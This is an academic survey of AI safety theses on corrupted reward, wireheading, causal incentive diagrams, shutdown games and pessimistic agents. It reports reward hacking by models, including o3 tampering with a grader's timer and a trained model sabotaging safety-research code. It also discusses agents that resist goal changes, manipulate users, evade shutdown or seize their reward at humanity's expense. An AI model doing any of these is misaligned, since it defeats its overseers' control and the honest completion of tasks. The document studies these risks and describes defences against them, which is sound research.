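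Everitt and colleagues prove that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well. For example, a robot has 100 steps to spend showering or baking cakes, both of which give an observed reward of 1 per step. In one possible world, baking is really worth 1 and showering 0. In another, these values are reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it bakes for 70 steps, it loses 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. It does best by splitting its time evenly, which loses 50 in either world, while the worst policy loses 100.

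The general theorem likewise shows that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs every world with one in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to keep the observations the same. The agent therefore loses in one world whatever it gains in the other.

They then make the problem easier by assuming that some states, such as the laboratory, are known to be safe and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can never get trapped and that good states are plentiful. Even then, an agent that knows its reward may be corrupt and tries to allow for this can do almost as badly as possible. The theorem therefore undermines the hope that a sufficiently clever agent would work out which rewards to distrust.

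### Decoupled feedback and quantilisation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so the robot's evidence about the shower comes from the sensor that the shower breaks. Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled reinforcement learning for a setting where the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. If at most one state is corrupt and the robot can get a report on the shower from each of three different states, at least two of the reports are correct, so the robot can trust the majority.

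This gives a way to compare methods that researchers had proposed for other reasons. In one, the agent learns values from stories, and a story about a flooded bathroom is the same wherever the agent is. In another, a supervisor assesses some states from a safe place. Everitt and colleagues judge these two the safest of the methods they consider. They are less confident about learning from a person's behaviour, the approach of Hadfield-Menell's Berkeley work, because the agent might systematically misread what the person does in a particular state. The majority argument also fails if the agent can corrupt many of the reports at once, which a very capable agent might be able to do.

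Quantilisation, proposed by Taylor, limits how hard the agent optimises. A quantiliser picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the very best. Suppose there are 1,000 states where the robot could settle, and 100 of them have an observed reward of at least 0.9. One of the 100 is the shower, the only state with an observed reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. A maximiser goes to the shower and gets no true reward. A quantiliser that picks from the top 100 chooses the shower only 1% of the time, so its average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

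If 60 of the 100 states were corrupt, the guarantee would fall to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The method therefore suits a world with many good ways to do the task and few ways to cheat. It seems less promising for a machine that can write to its own memory, since it may have countless ways to write a high score there.

The corrupted reward model is a fairly clear case of a safety concern leading to new definitions. Engineers with no interest in AGI could use these definitions too, since broken sensors and badly chosen scores affect quite simple systems. But the questions of which agents can cope with corruption, and how much they must know to do so, come from thinking about agents that might cause the corruption.

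### Agents that can change themselves

AIXI is modeled as separate from the world it acts in, but a real machine is part of the world, and its actions can change its own program. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) add this possibility to the standard model by letting each action affect the policy the agent follows at the next step.

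Whether the agent rewrites its own goal depends on how it predicts and evaluates its future. Suppose a robot's goal is to have clean rooms, and it will clean 10 if it keeps that goal. It could change the goal so that doing nothing counts as 100 clean rooms, but it would then clean none. A robot that foresees this and judges the outcome by its present goal compares 10 clean rooms with none and keeps its goal. If it judges the outcome by the new goal, it compares 10 with 100 and makes the change. A robot that assumes it will always follow its present policy expects 10 clean rooms either way, so it might rewrite its goal by accident or for some trivial benefit.

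The robot that judges by its present goal is the safest of these against wireheading. But it has the same reason to stop its owners from changing that goal, which is a serious problem if they got the goal wrong.

Everitt and Hutter later replaced this report with a journal article written with colleagues, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*. The article uses causal influence diagrams, the graphs that Carey also uses, to work out when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward.

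Everitt, Leike and Hutter's paper on decision theory also drops the assumption that the agent is separate from the world. Newcomb's problem involves a single choice, but most agents act, observe the result and act again. They found that causal decision theory extends to this setting in one natural way and evidential decision theory in two, because an evidential reasoner can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Suppose a predictor has filled the boxes according to what an agent will do tomorrow. The agent's choice of breakfast today is not evidence about what the boxes contain, but a plan that ends with taking only the opaque box is. The agent may therefore act differently today depending on which version it follows.

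### Catt's thesis

Catt, who began at ANU in July 2018, had a different aim from Leike. Leike had written that the goal was not to make AI more capable, and that AIXI describes strong AI but is not a recipe for building it. Catt argues that researchers who keep improving approximations of AIXI will eventually arrive at practical AGI.

Most of the thesis serves that aim. Catt uses a computer proof assistant to check properties of K, the measure of simplicity in AIXI's formula. Other chapters use large language models to give agents a common set of actions, and show that a Bayesian agent can learn as well from rewards of 0 and 1 as from a finer scale.

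Two chapters return to exploration, and their results are in tension. One presents Inq, an agent that explores at random and meets the strongest standard of asymptotic optimality, which no deterministic agent can meet. The next shows that *any* asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, which makes the drawback of Leike's repair explicit. To be sure that it is not missing something, such an agent has to keep trying things forever, so if one of them is fatal, it will eventually try it.

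Catt's alternative, an agent called Mentee, gives up asymptotic optimality. It explores only by following a human mentor, asks for help less and less often, and learns to do better than the mentor. In 20 runs on a 10-by-10 grid with traps, Mentee outperformed asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell in.

According to Catt's declaration of authorship, both chapters come from papers with Cohen as first author, and Catt's main contribution to each was the experiments. The safety work in Catt's thesis therefore owes a lot to Cohen, who went on to write about cautious agents at Oxford. This complicates the picture of a safety question passing from one ANU student to the next.

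### Which questions came from MIRI

Leike's most damaging results came from inside Hutter's programme. They answer questions about Hutter's own agent, and Leike published the work on bad priors and computability with Hutter alone. Orseau and Tor Lattimore, whose ANU thesis on general reinforcement learning preceded Leike's, also co-wrote the paper on Thompson sampling. Of the fifteen papers that Leike lists from the doctorate, only the one on the grain of truth has co-authors from MIRI. Even that paper addresses a problem from a list of open questions that Hutter had published in 2009, and MIRI supplied the reflective oracles. Hutter continued to work on the subject, and the bibliography *Marcus Hutter* includes a paper on grains of truth from August 2025.

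MIRI's influence is easier to see in Everitt's work. According to their acknowledgements, his co-authored papers on sequential decision theory and on self-modification both began at MIRIx workshops, which local groups ran with MIRI's sponsorship. Taylor, who proposed quantilisation, was also at MIRI. Everitt and Hutter credit the philosopher Toby Ord, then at FHI, with the initial idea of sorting wireheading into types.

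Everitt and colleagues cite a page of Hutter's 2005 book for an early discussion of reward hacking, alongside later work by Bostrom and others. An ANU student could therefore have found the wireheading problem in their advisor's book, though it was a minor topic at ANU until Everitt wrote his thesis on it. Three of the corrupted-reward paper's five authors worked at DeepMind, so by 2017 the research already depended on people outside the university.

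### Whether ideal agents tell us about trained ones

A common objection is that nobody will ever build AIXI, so theorems about it have little relevance to the neural networks that companies train. Leike partly concedes this, remarking that neural networks easily outperform approximations of AIXI.

Everitt and Hutter reply that an intelligent agent has an incentive to reason in a more Bayesian way, so agents may come closer to the ideal as they improve. They add that a network's possible settings correspond roughly to AIXI's possible environments, and that training makes a network favour some settings over others, much as a prior favours some environments. They also warn that this comparison is limited, because networks update on evidence much less perfectly than the theory assumes. That caution seems right, and the incentive argument also assumes that the system already acts like an agent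 with a stable goal, which is part of what the critics doubt.

The objection is weaker against the work on corrupted reward. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any policy in a world with finitely many states, and a neural network is one way to implement a policy. So the network needs some source of information besides the reward signal, however well you train it.

A network that explores by acting at random won't get stuck as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior, but it can still fail to find any reward. Leike gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where the player has to pass several obstacles before scoring. DeepMind's DQN algorithm, which did well on many other games, scored nothing there. If a first reward took 20 correct moves in a row with four options each time, random play would find it about once in a trillion attempts. Based on the theory, Leike recommends exploring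 with a sustained plan instead of isolated random moves.

Leike wrote in 2016 that reinforcement learning algorithms couldn't wirehead because they weren't smart enough to understand their own workings. That had changed by 2025. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The model instead found the answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and when they later asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Everitt's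 model describes the gap between a high score and a finished task, but it gave no reason to expect the sabotage, because it deals with the reward an agent collects and not with how chasing a corrupt reward changes the agent's behaviour on other tasks.

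## Oxford: causal models of what an agent has reason to influence

Everitt's work at ANU left designers with the practical question of which parts of the world a given system will have reason to interfere with. In his Oxford thesis, Carey tries to answer it before anyone trains the system, using a rough causal model. Fox's thesis extends the method to several agents with different goals.

### Drawing the diagram

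Carey illustrates the method with a system that recommends posts to a user and aims for as many clicks as possible. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests, but not change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

A causal influence diagram of this system starts with the decision, which is what posts to show, and the utility, which is clicks. The posts may change the user's opinions, so the diagram has separate variables for the opinions before and after. The system also needs some information about the user, for example a model built from past behaviour. Six arrows connect these variables:

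| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Model of the user | Past behaviour reflects opinions |
| Model of the user | Posts | The system sees the model before it chooses |
| Original opinions | Later opinions | People mostly keep the views they had |
| Posts | Later opinions | Posts can change people's minds |
| Posts | Clicks | Some posts are more appealing than others |
| Later opinions | Clicks | People click on what suits their views |

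An arrow into a decision means that the agent can see that variable before it decides. Every other arrow stands for a direct cause.

The diagram doesn't show how strong the effects are. To calculate anything, you need a formula for each variable except the decision, and probabilities for whatever is random. The agent's policy then determines the decision.

Suppose neutral posts get 6 clicks from a user and don't change the user's opinions. Polarising posts get only 5 clicks on their own appeal, but they also make the user angrier, and angry users click 4 more times. Polarising posts therefore get 9 clicks in total, so the system chooses them.

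### What the agent responds to

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would choose differently after some change to that variable. For example, if a user had started out with different opinions, the model of the user would have been different, and a good recommender would have shown different posts.

The test for a response incentive in a diagram with one decision starts by removing the arrows into the decision from observations that can't help. An observation can't help if, like a randomly assigned user number, it carries no further information about the utility once you know the decision and the other observations. A response incentive on a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to the decision. Original opinions and the model of the user pass this test, but later opinions don't, because they come after the choice.

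Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. People want a machine to respond to a shutdown instruction, but they don't want a university's grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. In Carey's example of such a predictor, race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the applicant's later grades. A predictor that takes the school as an input therefore has an incentive to respond to race, even if race isn't an input. It has no incentive to respond to gender, which is an input, because gender doesn't affect grades in the example.

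Carey proves that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning it would sometimes have predicted a different grade if the applicant's race had been different. Hiding the school removes the incentive, though it presumably makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

### What the agent has reason to control

An instrumental control incentive is closer to the original worry about dangerous machines. To test for one, let the agent make its best decision, but give the variable *W* the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. If *U*₍W(d)₎ is the resulting utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on *W* when, for every optimal policy,

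E[*U*₍W(d)₎] ≠ E[*U*]

In the example, the system shows polarising posts and gets 9 clicks. If the user's opinions stayed as neutral posts would have left them, the same posts would get 5. The system therefore gains clicks by influencing the user's opinions.

The graphical test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a chain. The system might do better with a user who had been angry from the start, but it can't change the user's original opinions, so they don't lie on one.

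Carey shows that this test is as strong as any test that looks only at the arrows. If no such chain exists, the decision can't affect the utility through that variable, whatever the formulas are. If a chain exists, some set of formulas produces the incentive. In one such set, the agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the chain copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but forcing the variable back to 0 reduces the utility to 0.

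An existing definition of intention, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, leads to the same graphical test. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if an option it rejected would have been at least as good had that influence been guaranteed. If the user were going to become angrier regardless, neutral posts would get 6 + 4 = 10 clicks, which is more than 9. By this definition, the recommender intends to make the user angry.

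### Side effects and two remedies

A system can also do harm that brings it no benefit. Suppose people stay up late reading the posts and lose sleep, but tired users click no more than rested ones. The system then has no instrumental control incentive on sleep, but it may have an impact incentive. An impact incentive exists when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from its value under some baseline policy, such as showing inert posts. The graphical test is whether arrows lead from the decision to both the variable and the utility. The variable need not lie on a path between the decision and the utility.

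Carey compares two ways to protect the user's opinions. One, a *path-specific objective*, rewards the system for the clicks it would have got if the posts had not changed the user's opinions. Neutral posts then score 6 and polarising ones 5, so the system chooses the neutral ones. The user's opinions may still change, but the system is not rewarded for changing them.

An *impact measure* instead subtracts a penalty when opinions move away from the baseline. With a penalty of 5 for making the user angrier, polarising posts score 4, which is again lower than neutral ones. But the system has a reason to control opinions, because it scores higher if it holds them in place. Carey thinks this could be useful if political content creators are pushing users towards extremism and the designers want the system to resist. It seems a bad idea for users who are simply discovering new interests.

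A path-specific objective requires an estimate of what the user's opinions would have been otherwise, which nobody can observe. An impact measure has the same problem if it compares each user with how that user would have been under the baseline. But Carey points out that designers can instead compare the overall distribution of opinions under the two policies, which they can measure by experiment. The thesis contains no AI experiments, though Carey reports that a related paper with Sebastian Farquhar and Everitt used path-specific objectives to make a recommender change users' preferences more slowly in a toy model.

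### Shutdown games

Another chapter of the thesis, Carey and Everitt's paper on human control, is about whether people could switch off an advanced system. In 2015 Soares and colleagues had informally described what they wanted from a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction. It would let its programmers switch it off, avoid manipulating them, keep the off switch working, and build only successors that behave the same way.

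In a shutdown game, the agent makes two decisions. The first can influence whether a person asks it to shut down, and the second is whether to comply. A separate variable represents whether the system and any other agents it has created really stop.

Carey's example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep its user talking. The conversation is equally likely to be good or bad for the user, who gains 1 if a good conversation continues, loses 1 if a bad one continues, and gets 0 if it stops. Without manipulation, the user asks the bot to stop exactly when the conversation is bad, but the bot can manipulate the user into asking for the opposite.

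If the bot obeys users without manipulating them, they gain 0.5 on average. If it manipulates them and obeys, they lose 0.5. If it manipulates them and does the opposite of what they ask, they gain 0.5. This last bot benefits its users as much as the first, but they have no control over it.

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system certainly shuts down if the person asks it to, even in situations where the person would not normally ask.
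- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be worse off if the system continues. The agent must make sure that this holds.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

Together these guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When continuing looks worse than stopping, given what the person knows, a vigilant person asks the system to stop and an obedient system does, so the person gets the utility of stopping. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the system had always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would give an expected utility of at least 0.

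Caution prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose a system has taken over an electricity grid, and its owners lose 5 if it continues and 10 if it stops. Vigilant owners would not ask it to stop, so even a perfectly obedient system would leave them 5 worse off.

The conditions also help explain why people might want control over a machine that already serves them well. The chatbot that reverses its users' requests would fail them every time if they came to care only about whether it did what they asked. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when *any* change in the person's preferences and behaviour that leaves them vigilant still leaves them at least as well off as under shutdown. This partly confirms a conjecture Michael Dennis made in a comment, that corrigibility might be the only way to avoid obstructing people.

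None of the earlier algorithms they examine guarantees all three conditions. For example, *utility indifference* gives the agent a compensating reward if someone asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by preventing the request. But the agent then plans as if no request will come, and it may create other agents that keep running after it stops.

Their own algorithm maximises any given reward subject to the three conditions, and works whenever some policy satisfies them. Its practical use is limited because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, a designer who knew that utility could build a machine to maximise it directly. The result is better understood as a standard for judging other methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer.

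### When an observation is worth having

Another chapter is about when an agent can do better by seeing something before it decides. If you win 1 for correctly guessing the result of a coin toss, seeing the coin raises your expected winnings from 0.5 to 1, so the observation is worth 0.5. When there is only one decision, the diagram's arrows determine whether an observation could have any value. The same test removes the random user number from the recommender's diagram.

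The problem is harder when an agent makes several decisions and forgets what it knew earlier. Suppose one player sees how a coin landed and holds up a card. A second player sees only the card and has to guess how the coin landed. The card is clearly worth seeing, since the first player can use it to pass on the answer, but the existing graphical tests could not establish this even in such a simple case.

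Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans prove that observations can have value in a class of such diagrams. They do this by showing that one requirement of the strongest known test, which Lee had published with Elias Bareinboim, is necessary for that class. They leave open whether the entire test is as strong as possible. Carey calls this work "at least mildly relevant" to causal approaches to AI safety, so it seems to be the chapter furthest from the original worry.

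### Who supplies the graph

All of these tests depend on someone drawing the right diagram first. Carey gives an example, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which two reasonable diagrams of the same machine give different answers, even though the machine's behavior is the same under both. The machine uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If you treat the actual reward as the utility, the future state of the world lies between the decision and the utility, so the machine may have an instrumental control incentive on it. If you treat the estimate as the utility, the future state is only a side effect, because the estimate depends only on the present state and the action.

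One reply is that designers often know which arrows to draw even when they don't know how strong the effects are, because they choose what the system sees and what it gets rewarded for. This is fairly convincing for the recommender but less so for a general assistant that can affect the world in ways its designers never listed. A cautious designer can add arrows to allow for such effects, but the tests can then rule out fewer incentives.

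A more ambitious reply relies on a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt. They proved that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it can achieve its goals under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. A sufficiently robust agent would then contain the missing diagram, and designers might be able to extract it.

Carey doubts that this solves the problem yet. Real systems can't cope with every possible change, so they need not have a complete causal model. Whatever causal model they do have may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where it is hard to read or alter. The theorem also covers what would happen after an intervention, whereas the incentive definitions compare two outcomes that can't both occur, such as the user's actual opinions and those they would have had after seeing different posts. An agent has less reason to learn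 about such combinations because they never occur.

Carey adds in the last chapter that the arrows show only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. A recommender that gains a tiny fraction of a click by changing opinions has the same diagram as one that gains hundreds of clicks. Carey notes that only a handful of later papers have used the incentive concepts in experiments. He recommends that future work start from a safety problem and use the concepts where they help, instead of developing them first and looking for applications afterward.

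### Causal games

A system's incentives may also depend on what other agents do. Fox deals with this by combining two existing theories. One is a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work the Oxford diagrams build on. The other is Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's *multi-agent influence diagram*, which gives each agent its own decisions and utilities.

Fox explains the hierarchy with a game about hiring. Workers are either hard-working or lazy and can choose to go to university. A firm sees whether they went, but not how hard they work. You could ask three kinds of question about this game:

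- **Association:** are graduates more likely to get a job?
- **Intervention:** how well off would a worker be if someone made them go to university?
- **Counterfactual:** would the firm have hired a lazy worker who skipped university if that worker had gone?

Koller and Milch's diagrams support only questions about association, while Fox's causal games also support questions about interventions and, in a more detailed version, counterfactuals.

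This requires adding a *mechanism variable* for each variable in the game, representing the rule that determines it. The mechanism variable for the worker's temperament is the share of workers who are hard-working, and the one for the hiring decision is the firm's hiring policy. Arrows between mechanism variables show which rules depend on which. The firm's best policy depends on which workers go to university, and the workers' best choice depends on the firm's policy, so arrows run in both directions between the firm's rule and the workers' rule.

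In Fox's game, a worker gets 5 for a job offer and pays for university, at a cost of 1 if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose that half the workers are hard-working. If the firm can't tell them apart, hiring is worth

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

per worker, and rejecting them is worth −0.5, so it hires them.

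The game has at least two Nash equilibria. In one, the firm hires everybody and nobody goes to university, so every worker gets 5. In the other, the firm hires only graduates and everybody goes. Hard workers then get 4 and lazy ones 3, or 3.5 on average. University can't separate the two types if the firm hires only graduates, because a lazy worker gets 3 by going and nothing by staying away.

Suppose the government closes the universities while the firm is hiring only graduates. If the firm doesn't find out before fixing its policy, it hires nobody and every worker gets 0. If it finds out first, it realises that the non-graduates are now a mix of both types, so it hires them all and every worker gets 5. The closure therefore leaves workers either much worse off or better off than before.

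In a causal game, these are interventions on different variables. If the firm doesn't know, the intervention changes only the workers' education. If it does know, the intervention changes the rule by which workers choose, and this affects the firm's policy through the arrow from that rule to the policy. A diagram without mechanism variables would not show the difference.

The answer can also depend on the equilibrium. Making university compulsory would lower the workers' average from 5 to 3.5 if nobody had been going, and would change nothing if everybody already went. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, therefore let people ask whether an intervention would have a given effect in every equilibrium or in at least one. They point out that this requires an assumption about how the agents make decisions, beyond the usual causal ones.

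Other chapters of Fox's thesis are closer to ordinary game theory. Fox shows how to split a multi-agent diagram into smaller games, which in the best case makes finding an equilibrium exponentially faster. The split also helps exclude equilibria that rely on threats nobody would carry out. Fox then studies games in which agents forget what they once knew. These games may have no Nash equilibrium in which each agent randomises separately at each decision, and Fox gives other ways to solve them.

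Most of this would read the same if Fox had never thought about AI safety. Hammond and colleagues' case study is about insurance pricing. Shutdown games are different, since hardly anyone would have defined obedience and vigilance for a machine without worrying that it might resist its owners. On whether the safety problem survived translation, Fox's thesis therefore fits the alteration view better than Carey's does. The framework could still be useful for safety if many AI systems come to interact, which is one of the reasons Fox gives for it.

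### Lewis Hammond and David Hyland

Fox's acknowledgements describe Lewis Hammond, another Oxford doctoral student, as "an equal first author behind much of this thesis's work". Hammond has an explicit safety motive, and the Future of Life Institute's *Lewis Hammond* quotes his view that AI systems broadly more capable than people may pose an existential risk.

It is unclear whether Hammond has completed a thesis. He said in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that, as of December 2023, he was finishing his PhD. The bibliography *Lewis Hammond* lists at least 27 papers from 2018 to 2025 but no doctoral thesis, which is only weak evidence that none exists. The list of theses therefore omits him, although he clearly belongs to the same line of research.

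His other papers go well beyond causal games, covering secret collusion between AI systems and games in which people delegate decisions to agents. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) addresses the safety problem of how a trusted but limited system could learn to get correct answers from more powerful systems that it can't trust.

In *A computational perspective on incentives in multi-agent systems*, David Hyland (2026) asks how self-interest can lead to good outcomes in a world of both human and artificial agents. This recent Oxford thesis is easily confused with Hammond's. Hyland belonged to the same research group as Fox, and Julian Gutierrez supervised him with Michael Wooldridge, who had also supervised Fox. The thesis draws partly on formal verification, the use of logic to prove that a system behaves as intended, which Wooldridge's group was already applying to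 games. It shows that the computer science department continued to produce theses on incentives after Fox left. But it is weaker evidence that the department continued to work on the safety problem, because its stated question concerns self-interest rather than the dangers of advanced AI.

### Everitt's part in the Oxford work

After the 2019 conversations with Carey at FHI, Everitt, by then at DeepMind, remained central to the research. The Causal Incentives Working Group, a network of researchers that formed around these ideas, listed 20 papers on its website in April 2025. Everitt is an author of 18, Carey of eight and Fox of four. The group asks anyone who wants to join its meetings to write to Everitt.

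DeepMind's share of the work varies across Carey's thesis. The incentives paper has five authors, at least two of whom, Everitt and Shane Legg, worked there. Carey and Everitt wrote the shutdown paper, and according to its statement of authorship, Carey led the project and came up with the definition of shutdown instructability and the guarantee of benefit. The paper on the value of observations has no DeepMind author. Carey wrote it with Lee and the thesis supervisor, Evans, and claims less relevance to safety for it than for the other two papers.

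In Fox's case, the main paper on causal games had five authors at Oxford and only Everitt at DeepMind. The five included Fox's two official supervisors, Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate, so the computer science department took part in the research as well as examining it. But Fox also thanks Everitt for having taken "a chance on me" and for countless hours of discussion. Everitt, who worked at a company and had learned the subject during a doctorate at ANU, therefore provided much of the mentoring that usually comes from a university.

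## Oxford: agents that might tamper with or exploit their reward

Carey's method can show that an agent may have a reason to control some variable, but not how far a very capable agent would go to control it. Cohen, a doctoral student in Oxford's engineering department at about the same time, studied that question for the case where the variable is the agent's own reward. Cohen's thesis argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of its reward, and then presents designs for agents that would not. Joar Skalse, in a later thesis from the computer science department, studies when one reward can safely be used in place of another and how much a machine can learn about people's goals by watching them.

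### Why an agent might seize control of its reward

In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box correctly displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. Engineers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The engineers hope the agent will learn which actions make the world better.

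Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may depend on the number on the box or on the number in front of the camera. These numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which hypothesis is right. The numbers would differ if the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, Cohen's supervisor, published the argument in *AI Magazine* in 2022. It rests on six assumptions:

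1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the camera hypothesis.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is possible, and costs little whichever is true.
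5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to try the card. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, and the test reduces its reward by 0.1. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can gain 0.4 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, far more than the 0.1 lost. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, the expected gain is only 0.04, less than the 0.1 it would lose, so it doesn't run the test.

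Under the last two assumptions, the card trick leads to catastrophe. An agent that has found the trick would try to keep the card in place forever, so people who would take it down are a threat. Even after dealing with them, the agent could use more energy to make its position slightly safer. The University of Oxford's engineering department publicised this conclusion in *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

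Each assumption also suggests a way to avoid the problem, by building an agent for which that assumption is false. The fourth doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, as the example shows. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) had already designed an agent that cares only about reward within a single episode and spends that episode sealed in a room with its operator. If the room is secure, then in theory the agent can't interfere with its reward in time to benefit, so the fifth assumption fails too.

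### Whether the assumptions are too strong

The third assumption is clearly false for some agents. Cohen accepts that a program that has only seen chessboards would probably strongly favour the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess, because a hypothesis about a memory cell in a computer on Earth would take much longer to specify. Cohen replies that most economically useful work involves the real world, so the agents that do it will already have a model of computers and cameras.

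A more basic objection is that training with rewards needn't produce an agent that wants reward. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what the monk cares about. An AI system might likewise understand where its reward comes from but care about something else.

Cohen replies with the case of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to treat reward as evidence of what counts as success, work out what produces reward, and do more of that. This amounts to pursuing reward, whatever deeper motive the agent has. Cohen adds that people are a poor comparison because they have innate drives that they didn't learn from reward.

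The reply works for an agent that succeeds at almost any new task, which is the kind the argument is about. It's less convincing for a system that mostly applies habits it learned in training. METR's report of o3 tampering with a timer shows that trained models sometimes interfere with their scoring, but not that reward is their goal. The practical difference may also be smaller than it seems, since some of the sceptics expect an advanced AI to seize the reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values.

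### The pessimistic agent

Cohen's main proposal breaks the second assumption, because the agent avoids experiments that a rational reward-maximiser would make. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define it in three steps:

- **Which hypotheses it keeps.** The agent ranks its hypotheses about the world by their current probability. It keeps the most probable ones, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. A higher β makes it more pessimistic.
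- **How it chooses.** For each policy, it finds the expected reward under whichever of those hypotheses is worst for that policy. It picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
- **When it defers.** The agent has a mentor, for example a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what following that mentor in that world would be worth. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, it defers. It also defers if its worst-case value is zero.

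For example, an agent runs a chemical plant and has three hypotheses. Under the first, changes to the process are harmless. Under the second, a new catalyst would clog the pipes. Under the third, any change would destroy the plant and end all reward. The expected rewards are:

| Action | Harmless (70%) | Clogged pipes (25%) | Destroyed plant (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant as usual | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
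| Raise the temperature | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Use the new catalyst | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

An ordinary expected-reward maximiser uses the catalyst, which has an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.64 for raising the temperature and 0.5 for the usual process.

With β = 0.6, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first hypothesis and also uses the catalyst. With β = 0.9, it keeps the first two, which have a total probability of 0.95. The worst cases are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, so it raises the temperature. With β = 0.96, it keeps all three. The worst cases are then 0.5, 0 and 0, so it runs the plant as usual.

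This last agent can still learn from its mentor. Suppose it draws the first hypothesis about the plant, along with a hypothesis that the mentor would use the catalyst. Following the mentor is then worth 0.9, which is 0.4 more than the agent's own worst case. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.4/2, or 20%. If the mentor then uses the catalyst and the reward is 0.9, the agent can rule out the other two hypotheses and use the catalyst itself from then on.

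### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Take any such event *E*, and imagine a copy of the real world that is identical until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Let *w* be the probability that the agent gives this copy at the start. Then the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*

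The proof uses the kind of punishing copy that Leike used to build a dogmatic prior, but here the copy makes the agent safe. Before *E* happens, the agent can't distinguish the copy from the true hypothesis. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy among its hypotheses, so any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers to its mentor.

The designers don't have to define *E*, or even think of it. This makes the theorem attractive, because nobody can list every way an advanced machine could cause a disaster. For the theorem to apply, the agent's hypotheses must include the real world, and working out whether *E* has happened must not take more computing than those hypotheses allow.

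Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. They give no limit on how long either takes, and point out that traps rule out some of the usual finite guarantees in environments this general.

The agent can need to be extremely pessimistic. If the copy starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in a hundred million. A long initial period in which the mentor takes every action would help, because the probabilities of the real world and its copy would rise together. Cohen concedes in a forum post about the agent, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to outperform people.

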